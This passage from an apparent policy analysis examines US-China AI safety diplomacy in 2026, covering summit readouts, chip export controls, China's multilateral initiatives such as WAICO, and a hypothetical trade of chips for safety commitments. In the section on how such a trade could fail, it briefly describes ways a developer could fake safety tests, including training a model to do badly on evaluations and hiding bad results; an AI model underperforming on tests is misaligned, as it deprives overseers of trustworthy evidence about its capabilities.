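Bessent set out American expectations in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times, he wanted the direct alert channel and an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

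The Chinese list does not mention chips, a clear change from Geneva. It also includes consequences for governments that don't report incidents, which is more binding than anything Bessent proposed in public. But the post is not an official negotiating position, and a state media account can propose strict rules knowing that Washington will probably refuse them. Chinese negotiators may also have had less need to raise chips in the AI talks because He Lifeng could raise them with Bessent in the trade talks.

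### Shenzhen, November 2026

Chinese state media were already criticizing US chip restrictions before the new controls came out. On 12 November, a China Daily editorial welcomed dialogue as a way to manage risk but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting AI cooperation while restricting high-tech exports to China.

Three days before the leaders met, China had two new grievances about AI. On 16 November BIS released its rule on remote access to advanced chips. The United States had also signed a declaration on AI with nine other countries. When reporters asked that day whether the declaration would affect the summit, Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, objected to drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive circles in AI, according to Jiemian, a Chinese news site.

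The foreign ministry responded to the chip rule on 17 November. Guo called it "typical economic coercion" and long-arm jurisdiction, said it went against what the two sides had agreed, and promised necessary measures to protect China's interests (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The claim that the rule went against an agreement is the most relevant to safety, because if Chinese officials believe Washington broke an understanding within two months of the state visit, they have less reason to rely on the next one. But Guo named no specific measure, and Xinhua's report contains no threat to the AI dialogue.

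Xi and Trump met for about an hour on 19 November. In an unusually warm gesture, Xi had greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The Chinese side included He Lifeng, Foreign Minister Wang Yi and Cai Qi, who oversees the internet regulator.

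The Chinese readout, which Xinhua wrote and the CAC posted on its website, has one sentence on AI from Xi, after the topics of Taiwan, trade, drugs, migration and telephone fraud. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI *anquan* risks and ensure AI always remains under human control. According to the same readout, Trump named superintelligence, along with farm goods and energy, as an area for more cooperation.

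The American accounts go further. Trump told NBC that the two leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI, as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

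| Subject | Chinese readout | Trump to NBC and Bessent to CNBC, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Xi wants coordination to keep AI under human control | Bessent says the leaders agreed on human involvement in military decisions |
| Military AI | Not mentioned | AI should not act alone in "major military actions" |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Not mentioned | Trump says both leaders favour them |
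| Chip controls | Not mentioned | Bessent says the H200 is still the best chip China can buy under licence |
| November round of the AI dialogue | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Nobody has publicly explained what the minimum guardrails are. Trump said he and Xi had not gone into a definition. The phrase could refer to the military principle Bessent described, to the exchange of testing methods, or just to a shared feeling that some rules would be good. On the same day, Trump said he would not allow strong regulation of superintelligence, so any guardrails would probably be limited.

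The military principle is clearer, but Bessent gave more than one version of it. He first described it as human involvement in "any" military decision that AI makes, and ended by saying that nobody should launch a major military operation without a human involved. Under the later version, a general could order an attack and leave an AI system to choose every target. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

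For now, Bessent's pledge is weaker evidence of Chinese willingness to cooperate than the 2024 one, because China has said nothing publicly about the principle. In Lima both governments published the nuclear commitment in similar terms, so Beijing can confirm such an agreement when it wants to. Bessent also had a reason to present the pledge favorably, since he called it one of the major achievements of a trip that produced no announcement on tariff cuts. China may still have agreed to the principle, which fits Xi's sentence about human control, and readouts leave out a great deal.

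### Whether the November round took place

It is unclear from the available accounts whether officials held the AI dialogue round that both governments had promised for November. EconoTimes reported on the 17th that neither government had announced a separate date. On the 24th, five days after the summit, the Chinese business magazine Caixin published an article on what the dialogue should discuss next. Its picture caption still described the next round as set for November, with no sign that it had happened.

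The two governments may have counted the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the dialogue, since Bessent had said the meeting would advance it. Officials may have met quietly on the sidelines. Or they may have postponed the round because they hadn't prepared enough, because the Nvidia scandal that forced Huang to resign had dominated the agenda, or because Beijing was angry about the new controls.

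This gap in the record matters more than the vague wording about guardrails, because delaying the dialogue would have been an easy way for Chinese officials to punish Washington for the chip rule without spoiling the summit. A leaders' summit is hard to cancel, especially for the host, but a government can postpone a meeting of officials with little embarrassment. Confirmation that the round took place on schedule would be fairly good evidence that the new controls had not reduced China's willingness to talk. If it were instead confirmed that China postponed the round and that its officials cited the rule, that would be the best evidence so far that controls do damage.

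### The controls and the talks side by side

The table lists the main changes in US controls aimed at China and, for each, the next time the two governments discussed AI risk at a meeting or agreed to hold such a meeting. Day counts to the Beijing summit are approximate.

| Change in controls | Direction | Next official AI step | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022: first chip rules | Tighter | Woodside, 15 November 2023 | 404 |
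| 17 October 2023: new chip thresholds | Tighter | Woodside, 15 November 2023 | 29 |
| 7 May 2024: some Huawei supply licences revoked | Tighter | Geneva, 14 May 2024 | 7 |
| 2 December 2024: memory and chipmaking tools | Tighter | Beijing, May 2026 | About 530 |
| April 2025: licence needed for the H20 | Tighter | Beijing, May 2026 | About 400 |
| July 2025: H20 decision reversed | Looser | Beijing, May 2026 | About 300 |
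| 29 September 2025: Affiliates Rule | Tighter | Beijing, May 2026 | About 230 |
| 10 November 2025: Affiliates Rule suspended | Looser | Beijing, May 2026 | About 185 |
| January 2026: case-by-case review for the H200 | Looser | Beijing, May 2026 | About 120 |
| 16 November 2026: remote access | Tighter | Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | 3 |

The three shortest gaps all follow a tightening, and no loosening was followed by an official step in under four months. This is weak evidence that pressure makes China more willing to talk, because the ten changes were followed by only four different steps, and for six of the changes that step was the same summit in Beijing. The table also leaves out international summits. If they counted, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 would cut the gap after the December 2024 rule from about 530 days to 70.

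The dates of leaders' meetings explain the gaps between new rules and the next talks better than the controls do. The presidents discussed AI at Woodside, Lima, Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. The talks in Geneva followed up on Woodside, and those in New York prepared for Washington. Governments usually fix such dates long in advance, so the gap will be short if BIS issues a rule the week before a summit and long if it issues one the month after, whatever Chinese officials think of the rule.

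The table doesn't include the most productive encounter. After its January change to the chip rules, Washington made no other major change before the September agreement, and the Beijing summit took place in that interval. The two governments created the dialogue and the incident channel during this fairly quiet period for export controls. This is what one would expect if new controls made Beijing less cooperative, but it is a single case, and it coincided with tariff cuts and a state visit.

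China has often been willing to talk about AI while the United States was tightening controls. It may have been partly unwilling in the first year, but it has since gone ahead with talks or agreed to them within a month of new restrictions in 2023, 2024 and 2026. Beijing has also shown that it can agree to something on AI without first getting relief from the controls. Xi made the nuclear commitment in Lima without any relief, and if Bessent's account is right, he did much the same on military AI in Shenzhen.

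Beijing retaliates mostly by restricting mineral exports. That hurts American companies, whereas cancelling a safety meeting would deprive the Trump administration of little it valued. Beijing may therefore have left the AI talks alone only because it had more effective ways to retaliate. If American leaders came to care much more about AI safety, threatening to leave the talks would become more useful to Beijing.

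Controls could also damage the work that has to follow summits, even if the summits themselves go ahead. The Geneva delegations met only once and spent part of that meeting on chips, and nobody has confirmed the November round. Working officials would have to define a reportable incident or compare safety tests, so holding a summit after a new chip rule doesn't prove that cooperation at their level will continue. However, an American election also followed Geneva and may be enough to explain why there was no second round.

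### Other reasons to talk in 2026

Trade gave both governments a reason to continue all their talks. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to Ng, and they were still negotiating the tariff cuts when they met in Shenzhen. The new Board of Trade had first met six days earlier. Because He Lifeng and Bessent handled both trade and AI, Beijing might have endangered things it wanted more by refusing to discuss AI. An agreement to talk about AI may partly result from wanting lower tariffs.

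The two presidents also had personal reasons to make the meetings succeed. Xi was hosting the Asia-Pacific summit and wanted to show that China could manage its relationship with Washington. Trump had just suffered losses in the midterm elections. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that both sides might want to start with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, rather than AI or chips. A statement that humans should stay in charge of AI is as easy to make as a deal on farm trade, and it sounds more important.

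Advances in AI hacking may well have done more than any export rule to revive the talks, though this is only an inference from the timing. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because it was so good at hacking, and the Beijing summit came a month later. China's state security minister warned about Mythos on 13 September, a week before the talks in New York. A government that has just learned that AI models can break into its power stations has an obvious reason to want an alert line, whether or not the United States restricts chips.

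Both governments have also treated the same danger as a reason to compete. The Chinese minister wanted stronger Chinese AI security. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Fear of AI can therefore lead the two countries to negotiate while making each less willing to slow down.

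There are too few cases to separate these explanations. Isolating the effect of controls would require pairs of similar months in which only the chip rules differed. The closest pair is September and November 2026, which had the same leaders, the same negotiators and roughly the same AI models. Talks in September, when there was no new chip rule, produced a dialogue and a channel. On the public record, the talks in November, when there was a new rule, produced only a vague phrase and an unconfirmed pledge. That difference is consistent with some harm from the new controls, but equally consistent with diplomats having announced the easy things first, and with a state visit achieving more than an hour-long meeting on the sidelines of a conference would.

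### Agreeing to talk and accepting limits

Nothing either government has agreed to would stop or delay an AI model. The meetings in Geneva and New York produced only discussion. The one in Washington produced an agreement to share some information, and the one in Lima produced a principle about nuclear weapons that neither military would have found hard to accept. No public agreement sets a level of capability at which development must pause, requires a test before release, or lets one country inspect the other's laboratories.

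China's willingness to talk is therefore poor evidence that it would accept limits. Talks let Beijing appear responsible, learn how Washington thinks about the most advanced models, and complain about chip controls without slowing any Chinese company. A limit would require Beijing to give up something, so new export controls could make it much less willing to accept a ceiling on training without reducing its interest in talks.

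The same is true of the United States. The Biden administration kept its controls out of the negotiation in Geneva. The Straits Times reports that Trump wanted to leave AI where it was, and in September was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent planned to use the dialogue only to exchange good practice and send alerts. After the Shenzhen meeting, he said the pledge on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", which is presumably part of why it appealed to both sides.

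Xi publicly asked for more AI safeguards than Trump did in 2026, but that doesn't show he would accept more. A leader whose companies are behind can call for safeguards with little risk of having to adopt them if he expects the leading country to refuse. Neither government has publicly offered a specific limit on its own developers in exchange for one on the other's. The talks therefore haven't shown how tightening or loosening chip controls would affect China's willingness to make that kind of agreement, which would matter most.

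## What China seeks from multilateral AI governance

China has signed far more on AI with large groups of countries than with the United States alone. Since 2023 it has joined two summit declarations, steered a resolution through the UN, published a global action plan and founded an international organisation. None of these limits what a developer may build, but they show what Beijing asks for when most of the governments involved cannot withhold chips from it, and how often it still brings up American restrictions.

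### Bletchley, New York and Paris

The Bletchley Declaration, signed at a British summit on AI safety in November 2023, is China's earliest and strongest multilateral statement about extreme risk. The United States, 26 other countries and the European Union also signed it. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or problems of control, but they promised only to identify risks together and develop their own national policies. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science, told the summit that countries of any size had "equal rights to develop and use AI".

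China did not sign the more specific statement that followed in Seoul in May 2024, though it took part in the ministers' meeting. In the statement, ministers from 27 countries, including the United States, and the EU agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks, such as a model helping people make chemical weapons or evading human oversight. China may have disliked the forum more than the content, since it prefers to negotiate at the UN. Still, the statement was not binding, and China did not commit even to discussing where the thresholds should be.

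Six weeks later the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, drafted by China, on AI capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries obtain the skills, data and computing infrastructure to use AI. More than 140 countries sponsored it, and the United States supported it. It also calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. Chinese diplomats can cite those words against chip controls, but American diplomats could accept them because they don't mention controls. In March, China had co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI. Both resolutions are non-binding and cover only civilian AI.

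In February 2025, China was among about 60 signatories of a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris summit. The statement covers access, jobs and energy use at length but barely mentions catastrophic risk. The United States and Britain refused to sign it. China had earlier signed a summit text that warned of catastrophe, but it declined to sign one in Seoul that tied the warning to a specific task.

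### The 2025 Action Plan

China had more control over the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which it released at the World AI Conference on 26 July 2025. The plan's 13 points contain the five demands that recur in Chinese AI diplomacy. Quotations here come from the translation by Geopolitechs (2025).

| Demand | In the Action Plan | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A central role for the UN | The UN as "the primary channel" (point 11) | Foreign ministry statements after the Geneva and Washington meetings |
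| Equal rights to develop AI | Respect for "national sovereignty, and developmental differences" (point 11) | Wu's speech at Bletchley |
| Help for poorer countries | Infrastructure, joint laboratories and training (point 12) | The UN resolution of July 2024 |
| Open-source sharing | Cross-border open-source communities (point 5) | Xi's speech of July 2026 |
| No technology barriers | "reduce and eliminate technological barriers" (point 2) | The call for a "non-discriminatory" environment in the UN resolution |

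The phrase about barriers is five words long and comes eight points before the point on safety, which runs to about 100 words. The order matters little, because points 2 to 9 are nearly all about development and standards, where a complaint about barriers belongs. China was blunter in the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, where it opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, just before it called for testing based on levels of risk. In his 2026 speech, Xi made the complaint after the passage on risk.

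China's wording seems to depend on whether other governments have to agree to it. China refers to coercion in texts it writes alone, but to "non-discriminatory" conditions in texts that other governments must sign. The multilateral texts are therefore a poor guide to how strongly Beijing objects to US export controls.

On safety, China's plan proposed that governments assess risks promptly, build testing systems, share information about threats and prepare for emergencies. It also called for more research on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. A later point includes mutual recognition of safety-testing platforms, which would let one country rely on another's tests. These proposals are sensible, and several would be useful against extreme risks, but the plan doesn't mention weapons of mass destruction or loss of control, or specify anything a model must never be able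 to do.

On the evening before the plan came out, Andrew Yao and other scientists released a statement in Shanghai urging governments to agree on verifiable global red lines and set up an international body to coordinate them. The plan does not mention red lines. Officials must have finished it before the statement was released, so the omission was not a response to the scientists, but they had known of the idea since at least 2023, when the same group proposed it in Oxford.

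China also supported two UN bodies in the plan, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. The General Assembly set the terms for both a month later in Resolution 79/325. The panel's job is to summarise evidence without prescribing policy, and it has no authority over governments or companies.

### WAICO

The largest Chinese initiative is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed on the day of the Action Plan. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more had joined by the time of SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an account by a European project that follows Chinese standards policy:

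- 16 members that SESEC counts as Asian, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Vietnam and Iran
- 13 in Africa, including South Africa, Kenya, Ethiopia and Algeria
- five in Latin America and the Caribbean, of which Brazil is by far the largest
- Belarus, Serbia and Georgia

Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said in November that there were 38 founding members, according to Xinhua. SESEC repeats a Chinese centre's estimate that the members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. The population figure looks high, since the members' share is closer to 40%, and China accounts for more than a third of that. Apart from China, none of the 37 members on SESEC's list is home to a leading developer of frontier models.

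Any state may join WAICO. Its Council makes decisions, which a Secretariat carries out, and can admit observers and set up working groups. The organisation's functions include harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open source, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by RCC, a regional communications body to which six WAICO members belong.

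WAICO so far has no safety function, although its founding agreement commits members to mitigating risks and promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI", according to SESEC's summary. Neither SESEC nor RCC describes any power to test models, inspect laboratories, demand reports of accidents or set limits. After the signing, Xinhua announced three priorities, none of them about safety: capacity-building, matching countries that need AI technology with those that supply it, and support for the UN. Xinhua also assured governments that joining would not bring "unnecessary constraints" (不必要的约束和限制) on their AI development. That wording allows for necessary constraints, but an organisation meant to restrain dangerous AI would be unlikely to promote itself this way.

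The Council could still create a working group on frontier risks, which might help pass on testing methods to countries that lack them. The group could not do much about a race between the two leading countries, because one of them is not a member.

WAICO is not yet running. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, Guo said that China was the first member to ratify it and was still working to get the organisation running, with a focus on practical cooperation with the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America).

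The organisation fits awkwardly with China's demand that the UN come first, since it operates outside the UN system, as Caixin Global (2026) notes. Chinese officials had already called it a "useful supplement" to the UN, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, seemed to have no objection. He attended the signing and described WAICO as a "natural development" of China's 2023 Initiative, as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports. But China's support for a separate organisation with headquarters in Shanghai suggests that it does not want all AI diplomacy to go through the UN.

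### Common rules, leadership or chips

Observers explain this diplomacy in different ways. China may sincerely want common rules on AI, or it may be trying to lead developing countries or build a coalition against export controls.

The search for common rules would explain why China signed at Bletchley and backed the UN panel, and why its plan includes shared testing and emergency response. It would also fit the founding document of CnAISDA, China's network of AI safety institutions, which combined work through the UN with coordination among national AI safety institutes, according to AI Frontiers. Those institutes have much of the expertise on extreme risk. In July 2026, the CAC also published an initiative on governing AI agents. However, if common rules were Beijing's main aim, it would presumably have proposed some. It has proposed frameworks, platforms and dialogues without saying what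 they should forbid. It also did not sign the statement on thresholds at Seoul, and it focused its 2026 diplomacy on an organisation that the other leading AI powers have not joined.

More of the provisions fit an aim of leading developing countries. That aim accounts for WAICO's membership and priorities, the UN resolution, and most of what Xi offered in Shanghai, including a Chinese weather-warning tool for 30 countries (Ng and Chan, 2026, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*). Leading these countries would also benefit Chinese companies. Schaefer, in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, calls WAICO a way of pushing developing countries onto Chinese AI technology. If WAICO harmonises its members' technical standards around Chinese ones, those countries may find it expensive to switch to other technology later. Kynge (2026), in *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO*, links the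 timing to the progress of Chinese models, arguing that China wants to set the rules for AI as it catches up with its American rivals.

In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, the American analysts Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) treat China's UN diplomacy as a danger to the American position in technology. But China's material offer is still small. Xi's 5,000 training places are spread over five years, so if WAICO's other 37 members shared all of them, each would get about 27 a year. Developing countries can also choose among Chinese, Indian and Gulf offers, as Dhanani (2026) argues in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*. Schaefer notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology organisations were not very successful. SESEC's list of members does not include India or Thailand, although Thailand's prime minister came to Shanghai for the conference.

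China's bid for leadership is a poor explanation for its language about risk. Few of WAICO's members have asked for protection from runaway AI, and China would lose little support among them if it dropped the subject. Xiaomeng Lu argues that a credible leader has to engage with other countries' fears, which suggests that the language is meant for a different audience. Lu's example in the DigiChina forum is the more than 200 AI researchers and former heads of state who signed an appeal in 2025 for binding red lines.

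The evidence that China is campaigning against export controls is mostly in the wording of its texts. It has complained about barriers, monopolies or discrimination in nearly every text it has written or sponsored since 2023. In a position paper for a new UN forum on digital security in July 2026, it asserted that countries should respect each other's "digital sovereignty" and choose their own paths of technological development. At the time, the United States was building its own coalition through Pax Silica, an American-led group launched in late 2025 to secure AI supply chains, which includes Japan, Britain and India. By August the United States was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Chinese institute's paper, summarised in PolicyCN's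 *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, openly presents WAICO as the alternative to an American approach based on export controls.

But ending the controls is probably not the main purpose, because WAICO and UN resolutions are poorly suited to it. WAICO's members don't make the chips, memory or chipmaking machines that China lacks, and a UN resolution can't force Washington to grant export licences. China has also kept the right to impose controls itself. In the Action Plan it asked only for the free flow of "non-sensitive" technical resources, and 15 months later it proposed restrictions on exports of its own AI technology. Its principle of sovereignty also has limits. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina doubts that Beijing would support Taiwan's attempt to build a language model on Taiwanese data.

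The bid for leadership seems the best explanation, and the complaints about export controls are part of that bid. A government in Indonesia or Brazil that worries about being shut out of AI can sympathise with a country that is being denied chips. The American remote access rule of November 2026 may have made this easier, because it requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil. All three had already joined WAICO, so the rule can't explain why they joined, but it gave them a grievance similar to China's. More such controls could therefore strengthen China's coalition without changing China's view of AI risk.

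### What China and the United States have accepted

Neither country has accepted limits on its developers in these forums either, but the two have avoided different texts.

| Text or measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul statement on severe-risk thresholds, 2024 | Did not sign | Signed |
| Seoul blueprint on military AI, 2024 | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
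| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | Not a party | Signed but has not ratified |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Signed | Refused |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Supported | Voted against appointing its members |
| Foreign inspection of laboratories | Not accepted | Not accepted |
| Agreed limits on capability | Not accepted | Not accepted |
| Mandatory reporting to an international body | Not accepted | Not accepted |

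Only the Council of Europe convention is a binding treaty, and it lets governments exempt national security. China took no part in drafting it.

The Biden administration signed texts about specific risks, while the Trump administration has refused texts that give international bodies a larger role. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by such bodies to take central control of AI. Under both administrations, China has generally welcomed new institutions and avoided specific commitments. This is partly because China gives up little by supporting UN bodies. A panel that only writes reports cannot slow down Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, and China can usually count on many votes in the General Assembly.

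China's response to the military blueprint suggests that Beijing cares about its status in negotiations as well as the content of an agreement. In September 2024 about 60 countries endorsed this non-binding document, which included human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but China did not. Two months later Xi accepted the principle of human control in a meeting with Biden. Chinese officials may have preferred to agree to it as one of two great powers rather than as one of about 60 countries endorsing a text that others had written. They may also have needed more time to consider it, or objected to other parts of the blueprint.

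### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. China does not appear to have responded publicly by 5 December, only five days later.

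Unlike WAICO, the G20 includes both China and the United States. China could readily sign the compact's provisions on human oversight and beneficial use, since Xi has said much the same. Disclosing incidents would be harder but possible, since Beijing has already agreed to an alert channel with Washington. Independent checks would be new for China, which has never let foreigners verify the safety of its models. Beijing would also have reason to question who was behind the compact, since Britain belongs to Pax Silica. If Chinese negotiators accepted independent checks without first demanding a clause on technology barriers, that would be the best evidence so far that China wants common rules for their own sake.

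## Whether easing chip controls could buy safety commitments

The United States could offer to ease its chip controls if China promised to test or restrain its most dangerous models. Analysts call this trade "chips for safety". Neither government has publicly proposed it. Sebastian Mallaby, who supported the controls in January 2023 but later changed his mind, told The Wire China in May 2026 that he would not give them up unilaterally but might loosen them as a "sweetener" for a safety agreement. Under that agreement, both governments would review models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and neither would allow powerful open-weight models. Banning those models would be a major concession for China, whose leading developers mostly publish their weights, so a first trade would probably cover only testing.

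### A worked example

Suppose Washington licenses 75,000 Nvidia H200s for one Chinese developer. In return, the developer tests any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations before release, to see whether the model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or evade human control. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) gives 75,000 as the reported limit for each approved buyer in May 2026. At about $25,000 each, the chips would cost nearly $1.9 billion. The 10²⁶ threshold is illustrative, but California's SB 53 uses the same figure to define a frontier model.

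If training runs at 40% of the H200's peak speed, the time needed to reach the threshold is

10²⁶ ÷ (75,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 3.4 million seconds

or about 39 days. A batch of 25,000 chips would need about 117 days, so the testing system would have to be ready within four months of the first delivery. The two governments could proceed in stages:

| Stage | United States | China | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
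| Before any delivery | Agrees on the tests, and on which results forbid release | Agrees to the same, and has the developer test a model that is already public | Both sides run the tests on the same weights and compare results |
| First 25,000 chips | Issues the licences | Has the developer declare every training run above the threshold | China counts the chips; the US checks where they are |
| Next 25,000 | Issues licences after the developer tests its first new model | Shares the results before release | The US repeats the tests once the weights are public |
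| Last 25,000 | Issues licences after a year without a violation | Keeps the testing rule in force | As before |

China could enforce its side by adding the tests to the CAC's existing registration process. On the US side, BIS considered a plan in early 2026 to base licensing decisions on how much computing power a buyer wanted, but withdrew it, according to Fudan University.

If the United States traded chips for safety commitments, China would find it much easier to check that the other side had complied. Chinese officials can count the chips on arrival, while American officials would have to trust a laboratory they cannot enter. Open weights would help, because anyone can test a published model. If tests showed that a model was much better at hacking than its developer had reported, American officials would know before they licensed the next batch of chips. But the model would already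 be public by then, and this check would not work for models whose weights were kept private.

Washington would also want to know that the chips had stayed with the buyer. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American advocacy group, supports a bill that would require chips to verify their location, and says location verification doesn't require a kill switch or backdoor. Chinese regulators may not believe that, since they summoned Nvidia in 2025 over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes easier exports for chips with built-in security features, but excludes China because buyers there might get around them.

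### How the trade could fail

Washington cannot take chips back once they are in China. If the developer stopped testing after the second batch, it would keep 50,000 H200s. McGuire says in a Council on Foreign Relations podcast debate with Mallaby, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, that halting chip exports would also take a few years to have its effect, whereas an American cloud company could cut off a customer immediately.

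Licences to rent computing power, which the November 2026 rule now requires for large clusters, might therefore be better to trade than chips. Beijing might prefer them too, since renting abroad leaves mainland data centres free for Huawei. But Chinese officials would know that Washington could cut off access during a dispute over Taiwan. A developer that had broken its promises could also try to keep renting through a front company.

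The safety tests are easier to fake than the chip deliveries. A developer could test a weakened version of its model, leave out bad results or train the model to do badly on the tests. It could also under-report its computing power to stay below the threshold. Inspectors in the laboratory would catch some of this, but China has never accepted foreign inspectors for AI.

Even an honest developer could release a dangerous model, because training compute only roughly indicates what a model can do. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, only 3% of the threshold in the example. More efficient software and distillation also keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. A threshold based on measured hacking ability, as the London signatories proposed, would miss fewer dangerous models, but someone would have to test each model to know whether the rule applied. Neither kind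 of threshold would cover a model that a company used only internally, unless the agreement said so.

American policy may also change, since an export licence is an administrative decision that this president or a later one can reverse. Delivering the chips in stages would limit the damage, because each side would risk only one batch at a time, but China's commitment might then last only as long as the supply. Once the H200 is obsolete, Washington would have to offer something better to keep the same commitment in force. Unrelated disputes could also end the deal. Beijing broke off climate talks in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, had visited Taiwan.

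Washington could also ease chip controls in exchange for something China would have done anyway. Mallaby expects Chinese laboratories to restrict models as good at hacking as Mythos for domestic reasons, and Moonshot reduced Kimi's hacking ability without any chip deal. Chinese officials might even delay useful safety rules so they can offer them in a deal. Chips are worth trading only for something Beijing would otherwise refuse, such as foreign checks on its tests. H200s are unlikely to be enough for that, since Beijing has left about 600,000 of them in storage in Hong Kong.

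### What Beijing has asked for

The claim that China has made easing chip controls a condition for safety talks rests mainly on *MAD problem* (2026), an Economist article. It reports, citing people familiar with the Geneva talks, that Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its controls on advanced chips. Other accounts are milder. McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, writes that the Chinese diplomats "complained" about the controls. The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024) says initial statements suggested that Beijing had "voiced frustration".

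The anonymous account may be accurate, since diplomats often demand things in private that their governments never make official. But if Beijing set a condition in Geneva, it did not insist on that condition when it made the nuclear commitment six months later.

Recent public statements in Chinese read as complaints about export controls. On 13 November 2026, a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether American plans to stop Chinese companies from using computing power abroad would violate the trade truce. According to the Chinese news site TMTPost, spokesperson Mao Ning replied that China opposed the "abuse" (滥用) of export controls and both countries should carry out what their leaders had agreed. Mao did not mention AI safety or set a condition. Officials may still have set one in private or in a less prominent document.

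Chinese experts have made many proposals for the AI dialogue, and few of them involve chips. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects several from May 2026. Xiao Qian suggested exchanges on safety testing, joint or parallel exercises, and a way to communicate about incidents. In September, her research centre, Tsinghua CISS, wrote in Chinese that the aims of dialogue were to manage shared risks, build technical confidence and prevent competition from causing a crisis. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants to extend the nuclear commitment to Britain, France and Russia. He also wants agreed red lines for AI in nuclear command systems, because he considers a total ban unrealistic. In an earlier article, *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, which CSIS published in translation, Tsinghua researchers expected more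 from talks on AI's social effects, crime and terrorism than from talks on defence.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on incidents and testing methods, but says China would not accept "being folded passively" into reviews that the United States defines alone. Researchers at Cai's centre add that China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" of chip sales as a substitute for fair market access. Both objections apply to the worked example, in which China would receive chips under conditions and might have to use American tests. Washington could meet Cai's objection by designing the tests with Beijing and applying them to American models too. The researchers' objection would be harder to meet, because a chips-for-safety deal makes chip sales conditional.

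### Four positions on the trade

Singer would reject any chips-for-safety deal and hold narrow talks on extreme risks. He argues mainly that both countries already have an interest in preventing misuse that neither can contain alone, so neither should need a concession to discuss it. Brookings makes a similar case using the 2024 commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Each government already thought this wise, so the two had to negotiate only when and how to announce it. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* is even more cautious, supporting talks but not signed agreements.

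This approach suits measures that each country would adopt alone, such as better tests. It would help less if safety required China to delay a valuable model, because countries that both want to avoid disaster can still disagree about which of them should make the sacrifice.

A second group would ease the controls because they damage trust. Fu Ying has made this case in China. In the United States, Mallaby argues that the controls give the country a lead of only about six months and make cooperation harder. He also argues that criminals and terrorists will certainly get hold of powerful open-weight models if the two countries don't cooperate. According to Domino Theory, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA Group thinks that publicly attributing Chinese progress to theft and loopholes also makes technical talks harder.

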